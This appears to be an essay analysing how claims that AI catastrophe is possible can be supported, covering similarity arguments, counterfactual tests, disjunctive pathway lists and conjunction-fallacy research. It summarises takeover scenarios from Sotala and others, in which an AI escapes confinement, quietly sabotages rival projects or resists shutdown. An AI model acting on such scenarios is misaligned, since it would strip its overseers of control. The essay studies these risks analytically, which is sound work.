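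No AI catastrophe has happened, so the rule can't show that one is possible. If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to draw the inference afterward. The rule does show that some parts of a catastrophe are possible, such as the plague that killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century and the break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026. But the claim that such parts could combine into a catastrophe needs another kind of support.

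### From similar cases

Sonia Roca-Royes proposes in *Similarity and Possibility* (2017) that we learn what could happen to one thing from what has happened to others like it. Her example, which Schoonen (2020) discusses in *Tales of Similarity and Imagination*, is a wooden table in her office. It isn't broken, but she knows that it could break because she used to have another just like it that broke.

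Since any two things are alike in some respect, the rule has to specify which likenesses count. Schoonen imagines a cat and a pillow that are both black and soft. The pillow is an artefact, but it doesn't follow that the cat could be one. Peter Hawke, who defends a similar theory, suggests that a likeness counts if it helps to cause the outcome in question. For the breaking table, the thickness of the wood counts but its colour doesn't. Roca-Royes adds that the fewer cases we have, the more closely they must match the new one. If only one table has ever broken, we need to know that ours is built in much the same way, but if hundreds of different tables have broken, it is enough to know that ours is a table.

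Schoonen's own version relies on kinds. Members of a kind share core properties that cause many of their other properties. For example, having atomic number 47 gives silver its melting point and conductivity. Schoonen argues that if one member of a kind has a property, any other member could have it. Someone who has seen one cat eat fish can therefore conclude that another cat could, without knowing anything about cat biology.

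Similarity can thus support a claim about possibility without our specifying a mechanism, provided that we have classified things under the right kind. Roca-Royes (2023), who defends this approach in *Inductive Knowability of the Modal*, grants that it can't support some claims about possibility and necessity, and counts some of these limits as virtues.

### Extinct species and conquered societies

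People who warn about AI often point out that humans have wiped out other species. Hunters drove Steller's sea cow, a huge, slow marine mammal, to extinction within about thirty years after the naturalist Georg Steller first described it in 1741. The passenger pigeon numbered in the billions in the nineteenth century and was extinct by 1914.

Part of this comparison is very strong. Humans are an animal species, and many animal species have died out, including our close relatives the Neanderthals. By Schoonen's rule, humans could die out too. We can draw this conclusion without describing how it would happen, but it doesn't show that AI could be the cause.

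The comparison between AI and the hunters is much looser. The sea cows bred slowly and lived around a few islands, whereas eight billion people live across every continent. The pigeons show that numbers alone don't protect a species, but neither pigeons nor sea cows could understand what the hunters were doing or organise against them. People could do both, unless the AI were so far ahead of them that their plans no longer mattered. AI also relies on people to maintain its electricity supply, whereas the hunters did not rely on the sea cows to maintain anything. Whether anyone could build an AI that far ahead of people is one of the main points in dispute, and the comparison can't settle it.

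It isn't clear that intelligence was what mattered. Brown tree snakes reached Guam around the end of the Second World War and destroyed most of the island's native forest birds without outwitting them. This may make the general danger look greater, since something can wipe out a species without being cleverer than it. But it weakens the argument that humans won by being clever, so a cleverer AI would be dangerous.

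The other common comparison is to the conquest of human societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men. So a large, well-organised society can lose power to a small force with better equipment within a few years.

However, neither force did this with equipment alone. Cortés had many thousands of indigenous allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population during the war. Pizarro arrived just after an Inca civil war. An AI would need substitutes for these advantages. Some are easy to imagine, since a system with money could pay people to help it, and a divided society would be as vulnerable to an AI as to Pizarro. But the Spaniards brought smallpox without having to plan it, whereas an AI would have to obtain or design a disease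 and release it.

The outcomes also differ from an AI catastrophe. The conquered peoples suffered terribly, but they did not die out, and more than a million people still speak Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. Mexico became independent after three centuries. The conquerors were human as well, so humanity as a whole never lost control of its future. (Other invasions failed. The Mapuche of southern Chile held off the Spanish for more than two hundred years. Such failures matter to how likely a conquest is, but a single success is enough to show that conquest is possible.)

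By Roca-Royes's standard, the lack of any known case of a machine taking lasting control of a society weakens both comparisons. Without direct cases, the indirect ones would have to match closely in the respects that caused the outcome, and they match only in part. They support the claims that humans can die out and that strong societies can fall quickly. They give some support to the claim that a much more capable opponent, if one existed, could defeat us, but very little to the claim that companies could build one from where they are now.

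### From what would follow

We can also find out whether something is possible by supposing that it happens and working out what would follow. Timothy Williamson made this into a general rule, which Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri prefer to van Inwagen's theory:

◇A is equivalent to ¬(A □→ ⊥)

Here □→ means "if the first were the case, the second would be", and ⊥ is any contradiction. In words, A is possible just when a contradiction would not follow if A were the case. The rule comes from two simpler principles. The first is that whatever would follow from something possible is itself possible. No contradiction is possible, so none would follow from something possible. The second, which holds on the standard logic, is that B would follow from A if there is no possible situation in which A is true and B is false. If A is impossible, there is no possible situation in which A is true, so a contradiction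 would trivially follow from A.

In *Counterfactuals vs. Conceivability as a Guide to Modal Knowledge*, Dohrn considers how we work out whether a piano will go up the stairs through a narrow doorway. We imagine carrying it flat, then turning it at different angles. We keep the piano and the doorway at their actual sizes throughout, because the question is about practical possibility. We conclude that the piano can go up if some angle works, and that it can't if every angle fails.

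The piano has only so many angles, but most suppositions can be developed without end, so we need to judge when we have searched enough. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri think that we often can, just as mathematicians can reasonably come to believe that a theory is consistent after many failed attempts to derive a contradiction from it. We also have to know what to hold fixed. Rusu (2025) illustrates this worry with gold in *Counterfactuals, Modal Knowledge, and Understanding*. When we suppose that gold has a different atomic number, we find no contradiction unless we hold its actual number, 79, fixed. Williamson replies that we hold such facts fixed when we ordinarily think about what would happen. Critics suspect that this requires us to know already what is necessary.

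A vague scenario does badly on this test when the question is practical possibility. A storyteller who says "the AI takes over" and notices no contradiction has barely begun to look for one. To look further, the storyteller would have to hold present facts fixed and ask, for example, who maintains the power stations and what the army does. People will also disagree about which facts to hold fixed. A sceptic may treat "people can always switch a computer off" as fixed, like the width of the doorway, although it is one of the claims in dispute.

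If something is possible, whatever would follow from it is also possible. This principle can be more useful here than the full test. Suppose a company could build a system that pursues its own goals and is better than people at everything, and that people would permanently lose control if the company deployed it. Then AI catastrophe is possible, and it is possible in the practical sense if the company could really build the system. We can conclude this without saying which route the system would take.

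This argument depends on the claim that people *would* lose control. Some sceptics accept that such a system could be built but not that disaster would follow. If the advocate says only that people *might* lose control, meaning that this could really happen, the argument assumes what it was meant to show. A sceptic can make a similar mistake by concluding that disaster is impossible because deploying a new system would not lead to it. The system may work as intended in the likeliest case but could still go wrong in a less likely one. Dohrn makes the related complaint that under Williamson's rule we consider situations that differ as little as possible from the actual one, when the informative ones may differ more.

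### From a well-supported theory

Bob Fischer, one of the two philosophers who analysed the floating iron bar, thinks that we know the more unusual possibilities through theories. In *Modal Justification via Theories* (2017), Fischer says that a person justifiably believes an interesting claim about possibility or necessity if and only if they justifiably believe a theory on which the claim is true, believe the claim on the basis of that theory, and have no good reasons to give the belief up. Fischer supports this with an analogy to games in the book's opening chapter, *A Theory-Based Epistemology of Modality*. The analogy is natural because someone who knows the rules of draughts can tell what a piece could do without having seen it happen. According to Biggs's review, the book deals with physical as well as metaphysical possibility.

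An engineer who understands loads can know that a sixty-tonne lorry could bring down a small bridge without picturing which bolt would fail first. The engineer's theory of loads supports the conclusion, even though many details of the collapse are missing. But if the theory is wrong, or nobody has good reason to believe it, the conclusion has no support.

For AI, the theory would have to describe what very capable systems do. One candidate is that a system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with most goals. If the evidence supports this theory, it also supports the possibility that some future system resists its owners, even if nobody can say how. To conclude that the system would win, we would also need a theory of how far superior ability can make up for human numbers and human control of the hardware.

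Neither theory has the kind of support that the engineer's has. Engineers have studied bridges that fell down, but nobody has a sample of AI systems strong enough to defeat humanity. Researchers can test the theories on weaker systems, but then have to argue that the results carry over to stronger ones.

Someone who believes in AI catastrophe because of a film, and later learns the theory to use in arguments, fails Fischer's second condition because their belief isn't based on the theory. The theory can still justify the belief for someone else. Critics therefore have good reason to ask which theory a vague scenario relies on before they ask for more detail.

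### What a claim of impossibility needs

When Ng says that "technology just doesn't work that way", he seems to be saying that AI catastrophe is impossible, not just that nobody has described a mechanism for it. That means it necessarily does not happen, and Rusu argues that knowledge of necessity is much harder to explain than knowledge of possibility. Everything that has happened is an example of something possible, but Kant wrote that we learn from experience only how things are, never that they must be so.

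Ng may mean something weaker. *Modals and Modal Epistemology* (Ichikawa 2015) lists everyday claims of impossibility that are true in some conversations but false in the widest sense, such as that no prisoner can escape from Guantanamo Bay. That claim is true only if we hold the present walls and guards fixed. "AI can't wipe out humanity" could be true in the same way if it means that no present system could get past the present obstacles. But both the systems and the obstacles may change over the next ten years, which is the period the warning covers.

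To exclude those changes too, a sceptic needs a law or limit that blocks every route. The conservation of energy, for example, rules out every machine that does work for ever without a source of energy, so a physicist can reject a new design without finding the faulty part. Nobody has produced a comparable law for AI. The shortage of energy and materials that one podcast guest pointed to would block only some routes. Even if no single virus could kill everyone, an AI might still use several, or leave survivors who never regained control. Some problems have been proven unsolvable by any computer, but human armies have conquered countries without solving one, so an AI presumably would not need to either.

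Comparisons with earlier technology can't fill this gap. Engineers have learned to control aeroplanes well, so if AI resembles aeroplanes in the right respects, they could learn to control AI well too. This inference from similarity is reasonable, but it supports only the conclusion that success is possible, not that failure is impossible. Roca-Royes does not offer her method as a source of knowledge about what must be the case. A sceptic who can't identify a limit that blocks every route to AI catastrophe can still say that nobody has shown it to be practically possible, or that it is very unlikely. The record of aviation is much better evidence that catastrophe is unlikely than that it is impossible.

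## What listing several pathways adds to the argument

A disjunctive argument needs only one of its pathways to be possible, which is partly why people who warn about AI tend to offer several. Listing more pathways can strengthen the argument, but how much depends on what the pathways have in common.

### "Or" and "and"

The rule for "or", written ∨, is simple:

◇(A ∨ B) is equivalent to ◇A ∨ ◇B

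"A or B" is possible if and only if at least one of the two is possible. So if every item on a list is impossible, the whole disjunction is impossible too, however long the list is. For example, an inventor with a hundred designs for a perpetual motion machine is no closer to building one than if he had a single design.

We can still know that some item on a list is possible without knowing which. Someone who has forgotten the code to a three-digit lock can list every code from 000 to 999 and be sure that one of them opens it, because they understand how such locks work and have left no code out. But nobody understands AI catastrophe that well or has a complete list of routes to it.

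Readers often take a list of possibilities to claim more than the author's argument needs. "The keys could be in the car or the kitchen" normally suggests that the keys could be in either place, an effect linguists call free choice. A critic who shows that one of Hinton's routes could not lead to catastrophe has therefore corrected something he seemed to be saying, but Hinton's conclusion still holds if any other route could.

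There is no matching rule for "and", because two things can each be possible without being possible together, as with the table and the bookcase. In a sequence, an earlier step can also use up what a later one needs. A car that can go 300 kilometres on a full tank can start full and reach a town 200 kilometres away, or start full from that town and drive 200 kilometres to the coast. But it can't do both without refuelling. A whole route is possible only if each step is possible in the situation that the earlier steps leave behind.

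A vague scenario leaves out some of its steps, so we can't check whether they all fit together. A second vague scenario might have steps that fit together, but it doesn't help us check the first.

### What five sketches are worth

Suppose that a speaker offers five sketches, and a listener gives each a 20% chance of describing a route that is really open, meaning that it is practically possible all the way to the catastrophe. If the sketches are independent, the chance that at least one route is open is:

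1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

So a listener who doubts each sketch should still think it more likely than not that some pathway to catastrophe is open. This is the strongest form of the disjunctive argument. A critic who calls each sketch improbable has not shown that the conclusion is improbable.

Now suppose that all five sketches depend on one premise, such as that people can build an AI far more capable than any human. The listener gives the premise a 50% chance, and gives each sketch a 40% chance if the premise is true. Each sketch still has a 20% chance overall, so someone who looks at them one at a time will notice no difference. But the chance that at least one route is open is now:

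0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 46%

The gap grows as the speaker adds sketches of the same kind:

| Number of sketches | Independent | All sharing the premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 49.7% |
| 20 | 99% | just under 50% |

If all the routes depend on the same premise, the chance that at least one is open can't exceed the chance that the premise is true. Adding a sixth route would raise the 46% only to 48%, while proving the premise would raise it to 92%. The speaker would do better to argue for the premise than to think of more routes.

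A shared premise also makes the list more fragile. Suppose the listener learns that one sketch fails, but not why. If the sketches are independent, the chance that at least one other works is 59%. If they share the premise, the chance is 33%, because one sketch's failure is some evidence against the premise. If the listener learns that the sketch failed for a reason specific to it, the premise is no less likely than before, and the chance is 44%. So it matters whether a critic's objection to one sketch applies to the others.

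All these figures are chances that a route to catastrophe is open, and the chance of catastrophe itself may be far lower. If there is a 67% chance that a route is open and a 1% chance that events would follow an open route, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.7%. The chance that a route is open is enough to support the claim that catastrophe is possible, but Hubinger's figure of more than 10% also needs support for the chance that events would follow it.

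The 20% was also an assumption. If the listener gives each of five independent sketches a one-in-a-thousand chance, the chance that at least one comes true is only about 0.5%. People who publish such lists seldom give these probabilities. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, analyses of catastrophic AI risk usually deal with uncertainty by discussing several scenarios, without building an explicit probabilistic model. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) is one exception. It presents the combinations of events as a fault tree, a diagram that shows every "and" and "or".

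### Sotala's lists

Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, has done more than most to turn loose lists into an argument. Critics had complained that the usual story needs a long series of events, each of which must occur. In 2016 Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, replied that there are several pathways, each of which could be enough by itself, so that blocking one would not make us safe. The post describes four ways in which an AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity:

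- Hardware improves faster than software, so that whoever finds the right algorithm can immediately run thousands or millions of AIs.
- AIs design faster computers, run on them, and design still faster ones.
- An AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one again.
- Companies and governments gradually hand over work to AI because it is cheaper, until large parts of society are under its control.

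Sotala introduces all four routes by asking readers to suppose that somebody has built a general AI, so anyone who doubts that premise will doubt the whole list. Sotala also points out that the routes overlap, because spare hardware could speed up the design of faster computers, which could speed up the design of smarter AIs. The overlap may make each route more credible, but it means we can't treat them as four independent chances.

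The same goes for *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a more recent essay on the forum LessWrong, which describes thirteen ways artificial superintelligence could go wrong and matches each with real precedents. The precedents make the scenarios less vague, but every scenario still requires someone to build a superintelligence.

In a 2018 book chapter, Sotala weakened this dependence. Sotala explains in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* that superintelligence matters because it would include whatever abilities a takeover requires, but an AI might have those abilities without being superhuman at everything. The chapter focuses on biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. Sotala adds that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal would need only ordinary human intelligence to start a world war.

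Adding a pathway that doesn't require superintelligence strengthens a list more than adding another story about superintelligence. In the example with the shared premise, a sixth sketch that doesn't need the premise, and has an independent 20% chance, raises the total from 46% to 57%. The main point of some sceptics in the podcast study was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. They would need a further argument against an AI that is very good at designing viruses and mediocre at everything else.

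Sotala's summary table lists alternatives under several headings: how large an advantage the AI has, how capable it must be before it stops cooperating, where its capability comes from, how it gains autonomy, and how many AIs there are. Under autonomy, the AI may escape, its owners may release it for profit or out of misplaced confidence, or it may stay officially confined while everyone follows its advice. A scenario combines an entry from each heading. In one of Sotala's examples, Google lets an AI adviser guide its strategy, and the adviser's code quietly sabotages rival AI projects until Google is the world's dominant power.

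The table allows roughly three hundred combinations, even ignoring the AI's threshold for turning against people, but they are not independent. Each combination needs one option from every heading, so all of them would fail if no AI could ever gain autonomy in any of the listed ways. Some combinations may also be impossible even though each of their parts is possible, as with the car and the coast.

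The pathways also differ in how bad their outcomes are. Sotala takes the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, enough for complete world domination, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and adds a *major* strategic advantage, enough to threaten a global disaster with ten million or more deaths. In one scenario, several weak AIs attack early to avoid being pre-empted by a rival, and they do terrible damage before people contain them. A disaster that killed ten million people would be among the worst in history, but it would not be an AI catastrophe in the sense used here, because civilisation would survive and people would still be in control. Sotala suggests that the turmoil could make a later, larger disaster more likely, which may be right but is a further claim. If one pathway on a list ends in extinction and another in a disaster that people recover from, the list as a whole supports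 only the claim that something at least as bad as the second is possible.

### Many ways to fail

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, used "or" differently, to argue that ruin is likely. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he was answering people who thought humanity would have to be very unlucky to destroy itself with AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better). Soares thinks instead that many things must all go right for us to survive, and he puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

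His requirements fall into three groups. The state of the world must allow some organisation to use AGI to prevent disaster and give it enough time to do so. Researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, which includes noticing every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it. And the organisation that reaches AGI first must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, under great pressure and without leaking its technology. If survival requires all of these, failing to meet any one is enough for catastrophe, so each requirement adds a way for catastrophe to happen.

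Soares sees that the requirements are not independent. A civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others, so he accepts that our chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He says that listing more problems can't push that chance below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. For example, ten independent requirements with a 70% chance each would leave a survival chance of about 3%. But if there is a 20% chance that humanity will prove competent enough to meet all of them, the survival chance is at least 20%, even if the list grows to a hundred. He also notes that some requirements can replace others, since a good enough technical solution might make global coordination unnecessary.

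A common complaint is that Soares states his beliefs in the post but gives few mechanisms or counterarguments. His main evidence of incompetence is the American government's response to COVID-19, including its restrictions on private testing. One critic replied that the Department of Defense would probably handle an AGI threat and seems much more competent. The post can't resolve this disagreement because Soares says little about how any of the requirements would fail.

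For the question of possibility, the more important gap is that none of the failures on Soares's list entails an AI catastrophe. The failures themselves are plainly possible. For example, a company could leak its technology or mistake a bad solution for a good one. A commenter under Soares's post observed that he assumes, without stating it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. Hinton's routes do lead to catastrophe, because he stipulates that they end in extinction, but they may not be possible.

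Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended the missing premise in the comments. He argued that evolution never selected human brains for science, that most people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, and that AI went from its first win against a professional Go player to beating all of them in about a year. These are reasons to think an AI could reason far better than we do, but weaker reasons to think it would win a conflict, because Go players have the same kind of pieces, whereas an early AI would start without an army or a power station.

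### A chain instead of a list

Soares's missing premise is one of the steps that Joseph Carlsmith wrote down and estimated. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a single chain of six premises about what will happen by 2070, with a probability for each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power | 65% |
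| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

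Carlsmith estimates each premise's probability assuming the earlier premises are true, so he is at least asking the right question, which is whether each step could happen in the world the previous steps have produced. He warns that people are bad at this. They may fail to imagine the earlier premises being true, or may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so that every extra premise lowers the result. He also warns that an argument with few premises can hide how many things must happen. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but this agreement is weak evidence because he had tried to keep the numbers consistent.

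Carlsmith's argument is a chain rather than a disjunction, but it is still vague in places. The fifth premise leaves open how damage on the scale of about six Hurricane Katrinas, his own comparison, would lead to a permanent loss of power. Many different events would make the premise true, so it in effect contains a list of routes. The chain does let readers see where the gap is. Someone who accepts his probabilities for the first four premises but gives the fifth a 1% chance gets an overall figure of about 0.1%, and knows which step to dispute.

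The 5% also doesn't prove that AI catastrophe is practically possible, because part of the uncertainty behind it is about whether people will be able to build such systems at all. Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable and reports that the result ranges from about 1% with low estimates for the premises to about 40% with high ones. Anyone who accepts even the low figure must agree that catastrophe is epistemically possible, but that was easy to establish without a chain of premises.

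### Listing the ways to survive

A third approach avoids describing the catastrophe. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), note that people tend to dismiss stories of destruction as speculative. They therefore ask how humanity would survive, and find four main stories:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
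- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying us.

Each story is a layer of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. With 90% for each layer it is one in ten thousand, and with 10% it is about 66%. (They include near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, and they look thousands of years ahead, so these numbers aren't comparable with Carlsmith's.)

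This is a fair challenge to confident sceptics. Suppose Ng gives an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will prevent very powerful AI. To keep the chance of destruction below 5%, he must also think alignment or oversight would work more than 75% of the time if such AI did arrive. Cappelen and colleagues think this needs an argument, since the survival stories are speculative too.

But their list of ways to survive has to be complete, because otherwise humanity might survive in some way that isn't on it. Sotala's list of routes to catastrophe can be badly incomplete and still show that catastrophe is possible, as long as one route is sound. Their method also requires the four failures to be possible *together*, and one failure can prevent another. Cappelen and colleagues themselves suggest that an AI accident could lead to a ban, in which case a failure of alignment would help to bring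 about a cultural plateau.

Failures can also make one another more likely. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, points out that people would probably oversee powerful AI with the help of other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Suppose that half of the ways oversight could succeed depend on aligned AI. Once alignment has failed, oversight has a 25% chance of succeeding instead of 50%, and the chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. The formula already uses the probability that oversight succeeds after alignment has failed. Grossi's argument shows that 50% is a careless estimate of that probability, even for someone who claims to know nothing, but it doesn't reveal an error in the formula.

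The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, doubts that the four stories cover everything. We might survive alongside many powerful AIs, none under human control and many with goals that conflict with ours, because they hold one another in check. Dung compares this with the fact that no single person has been able to destroy humanity. If the list leaves out stories like this, the method overestimates the danger. Arguments like Carlsmith's underestimate it because they leave out other routes to catastrophe. Dung therefore treats the survival method's estimate as an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe and the traditional method's as a lower bound. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of their estimates must be wrong.

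Cappelen and colleagues accept in their reply that their figure is an upper bound, and are happy to add Dung's scenario as a fifth story. But they doubt that the figure is much too high. When we guess whether a friend will come to a party, they say, we consider illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and it would be odd if the friend stayed away for some reason not on the list. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because we know why people miss parties from having seen many people miss them, and nobody has seen what happens to a civilisation when extremely powerful AI arrives.

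### "Or some way we have not thought of"

Adding an item that covers everything else makes any list complete by definition, without providing any information. Dung gives the example of ending a list of survival stories with "all the other scenarios in which AI does not destroy us". Dung objects that we can't estimate the probability of such an item when we have no concrete idea of what it contains.

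In Grossi's example, if the extra item has a 50% chance of saving us, the 6.25% chance of destruction halves to about 3.1%. But if the item contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of saving us, the chance of destruction drops to 0.39%. Without knowing what is in the item, we have no basis for choosing between these results or many others. We also don't know how the unknown stories would affect the known ones.

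Lists of catastrophes have the same kind of item. Sotala's table includes "something else" among the dangerous capabilities, and Hinton spoke of "countless other ways". Suppose that A and B are two routes that each entail catastrophe C. The list with its catch-all is then:

A ∨ B ∨ (C happens in some other way)

Suppose an argument lists two routes to catastrophe, A and B, and adds a catch-all, "or some other route." The whole list is true in exactly the situations where catastrophe happens, so saying that the list is possible is the same as saying that catastrophe is possible, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. If A or B is possible, the conclusion follows without the catch-all. If neither is, the conclusion depends entirely on the catch-all, and the speaker has given no reason to believe that any unlisted route is possible.

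There can be a reason to expect pathways beyond those listed, but it has to come from outside the list. A company that has fixed every known flaw in its software should still expect attackers to find others, because earlier reviews of similar software nearly always missed some. Someone could similarly argue that a clever enough AI would find pathways to catastrophe that people have overlooked, but that argument depends on what the AI can do, and the phrase "countless other ways" is no evidence of that.

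People have made incomplete lists before, but that doesn't favour either side. If they have probably missed some ways for AI to defeat them, they have probably also missed some ways to stop it. Someone who adds "or some way we have not thought of" to the list of dangers should let a sceptic add it to the list of defences.

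## Why detail makes a scenario less probable but better evidence

Suppose two friends disagree about whether anyone can get from Edinburgh to Milan by train in a day. One says you would probably go through London and Paris, which may well be true but doesn't settle the argument. The same friend then lists four trains with their departure times. Hardly anybody will take exactly those four trains, but anyone can look them up, and if the connections work, the trip is possible.

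Each detail added to a story about AI catastrophe makes the story less likely to come true, but without details nobody can check whether it could.

### What checking adds

If a detailed scenario D entails a vague claim V, such as "AI causes a catastrophe", then V is true whenever D is, and so:

P(D) ≤ P(V)

A scenario of ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the steps before it, has about an 11% chance of coming true. With fifteen such steps, the chance is about 3.5%. The vague claim is more probable because any route to catastrophe would make it true.

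The same entailment helps someone who tells a detailed story to show that catastrophe is possible, because if D is possible, so is V. If the story is meant only to show possibility, then its being very unlikely to come true is no objection.

Detail becomes evidence only when somebody checks it. Until then, a detailed scenario is less likely to be *possible* than the vague claim, because it has more steps that could turn out to be impossible. Suppose a listener gives a 30% chance that some route to catastrophe is open, and a 5% chance that one particular detailed route is. If a complete check finds every step sound, both figures rise to nearly 100%. If it finds an impossible step, the 5% drops to zero but the 30% falls only to about 26%. Nobody can run such a check on "the AI outwits us". Hearing that claim therefore gives us less reason to believe it than a detailed scenario that passes the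 check would, even though the claim is more likely to be true than any detailed version of it.

Only some details make a scenario better evidence. The itinerary would be no better as evidence if it added that the traveller wore a green coat. Naming the company in a story about AI doesn't help either, but explaining how the AI keeps its electricity on does, just as the departure times do in the itinerary.

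### Richer stories seem likelier

People often judge a detailed story more probable than the bare outcome it ends in. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) provided the best-known evidence in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described Linda to 142 undergraduates as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and said she had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

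Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. They changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they asked another group which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, but 36% of them made the same mistake.

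Another of their experiments is closer to the AI debate. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would also completely suspend relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension. Students made a smaller error of the same kind about floods. They gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance to an earthquake in California that causes a flood that deadly.

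Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that each forecaster saw only one of the two statements, so nobody could have read "suspension" as "suspension but no invasion". He then asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. That question is also fair to ask about writers on AI risk, since their readers usually see the story without the bare claim to compare it with.

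Adding a motive can also make a scenario seem more probable. Students thought it more likely that a suspect had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee at all. Similarly, an AI that kills people to stop them from switching it off may seem more probable than an AI that kills people for any reason, even though every case of the first is also a case of the second.

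Gerd Gigerenzer, another psychologist, argued that many such errors disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Some of Tversky and Kahneman's own results suggest the same. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. The second figure can't be higher, but 65% of the students made it higher. When students were asked for the number out of 100 men instead, only 25% made this error. The error rate fell to 11% when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

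We can't easily ask how many worlds out of 100 end in AI catastrophe, because we have only one world. But readers can at least write down how probable they think AI catastrophe is, by any route, before they read the scenario.

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can help establish that an outcome is feasible, but call them "highly misleading" as the main way to estimate its probability. One reason is that a scenario makes it easy to follow a plan that succeeds through likely steps, and hard to picture the many unlikely ways a careful plan might fail. This can lead people to overestimate or underestimate the risk from AI. A takeover story follows an AI's plan as it succeeds, so readers may underrate the many small things that could spoil it. Readers may also underrate the many ways a company's plan to keep its AI safe could fail.

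### Gaps in a list go unnoticed

People can overestimate a probability after reading a long story and underestimate it after reading a short list. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems". Some people saw only three of the six, plus "all other problems". Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged under each heading.

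If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved all of its share to "all other problems". They moved only a small part of it, according to the fuller account of the experiment by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*:

| Who answered, and which branches were missing | Share that "all other problems" should have had | Share it got |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people: starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
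| Ordinary people: battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Car mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, but they accounted for less than half of what was missing. A second experiment repeated the result, and people who saw a shortened diagram also judged a car less likely overall to fail to start. By the 1990s the result was familiar enough that Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, took it as their starting point and tested three explanations for it.

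So a sceptic who hears of two routes to AI catastrophe, and finds both weak, will probably give too little weight to routes that nobody mentioned. Engineers can also overlook ways for a system to fail. Slovic and colleagues mention the DC-10 airliner, whose designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. Ng's comparison of AI with aeroplanes must account for such cases, although engineers did learn from them. Conversely, someone who has read ten ways for AI to win and two ways for people to stop it will probably underrate the defences that aren't on the list.

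Researchers on AI risk may be less prone to this than the mechanics. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a 2019 survey in which researchers divided the risk among five named scenarios and "Other". The median share for "Other" was 20%. Nobody can say whether that is too low, because AI risk, unlike the car, has no full diagram to compare it with.

### Unpacking and imagining

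Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained the car experiment and many others with one idea, which is that people judge the probability of a *description* rather than of the event it describes. "Death in an accident" and "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" are the same event, but people tend to give the longer description a higher probability. In the theory, each description has a certain amount of support, written s, and the judged probability of a hypothesis A against its alternative B is:

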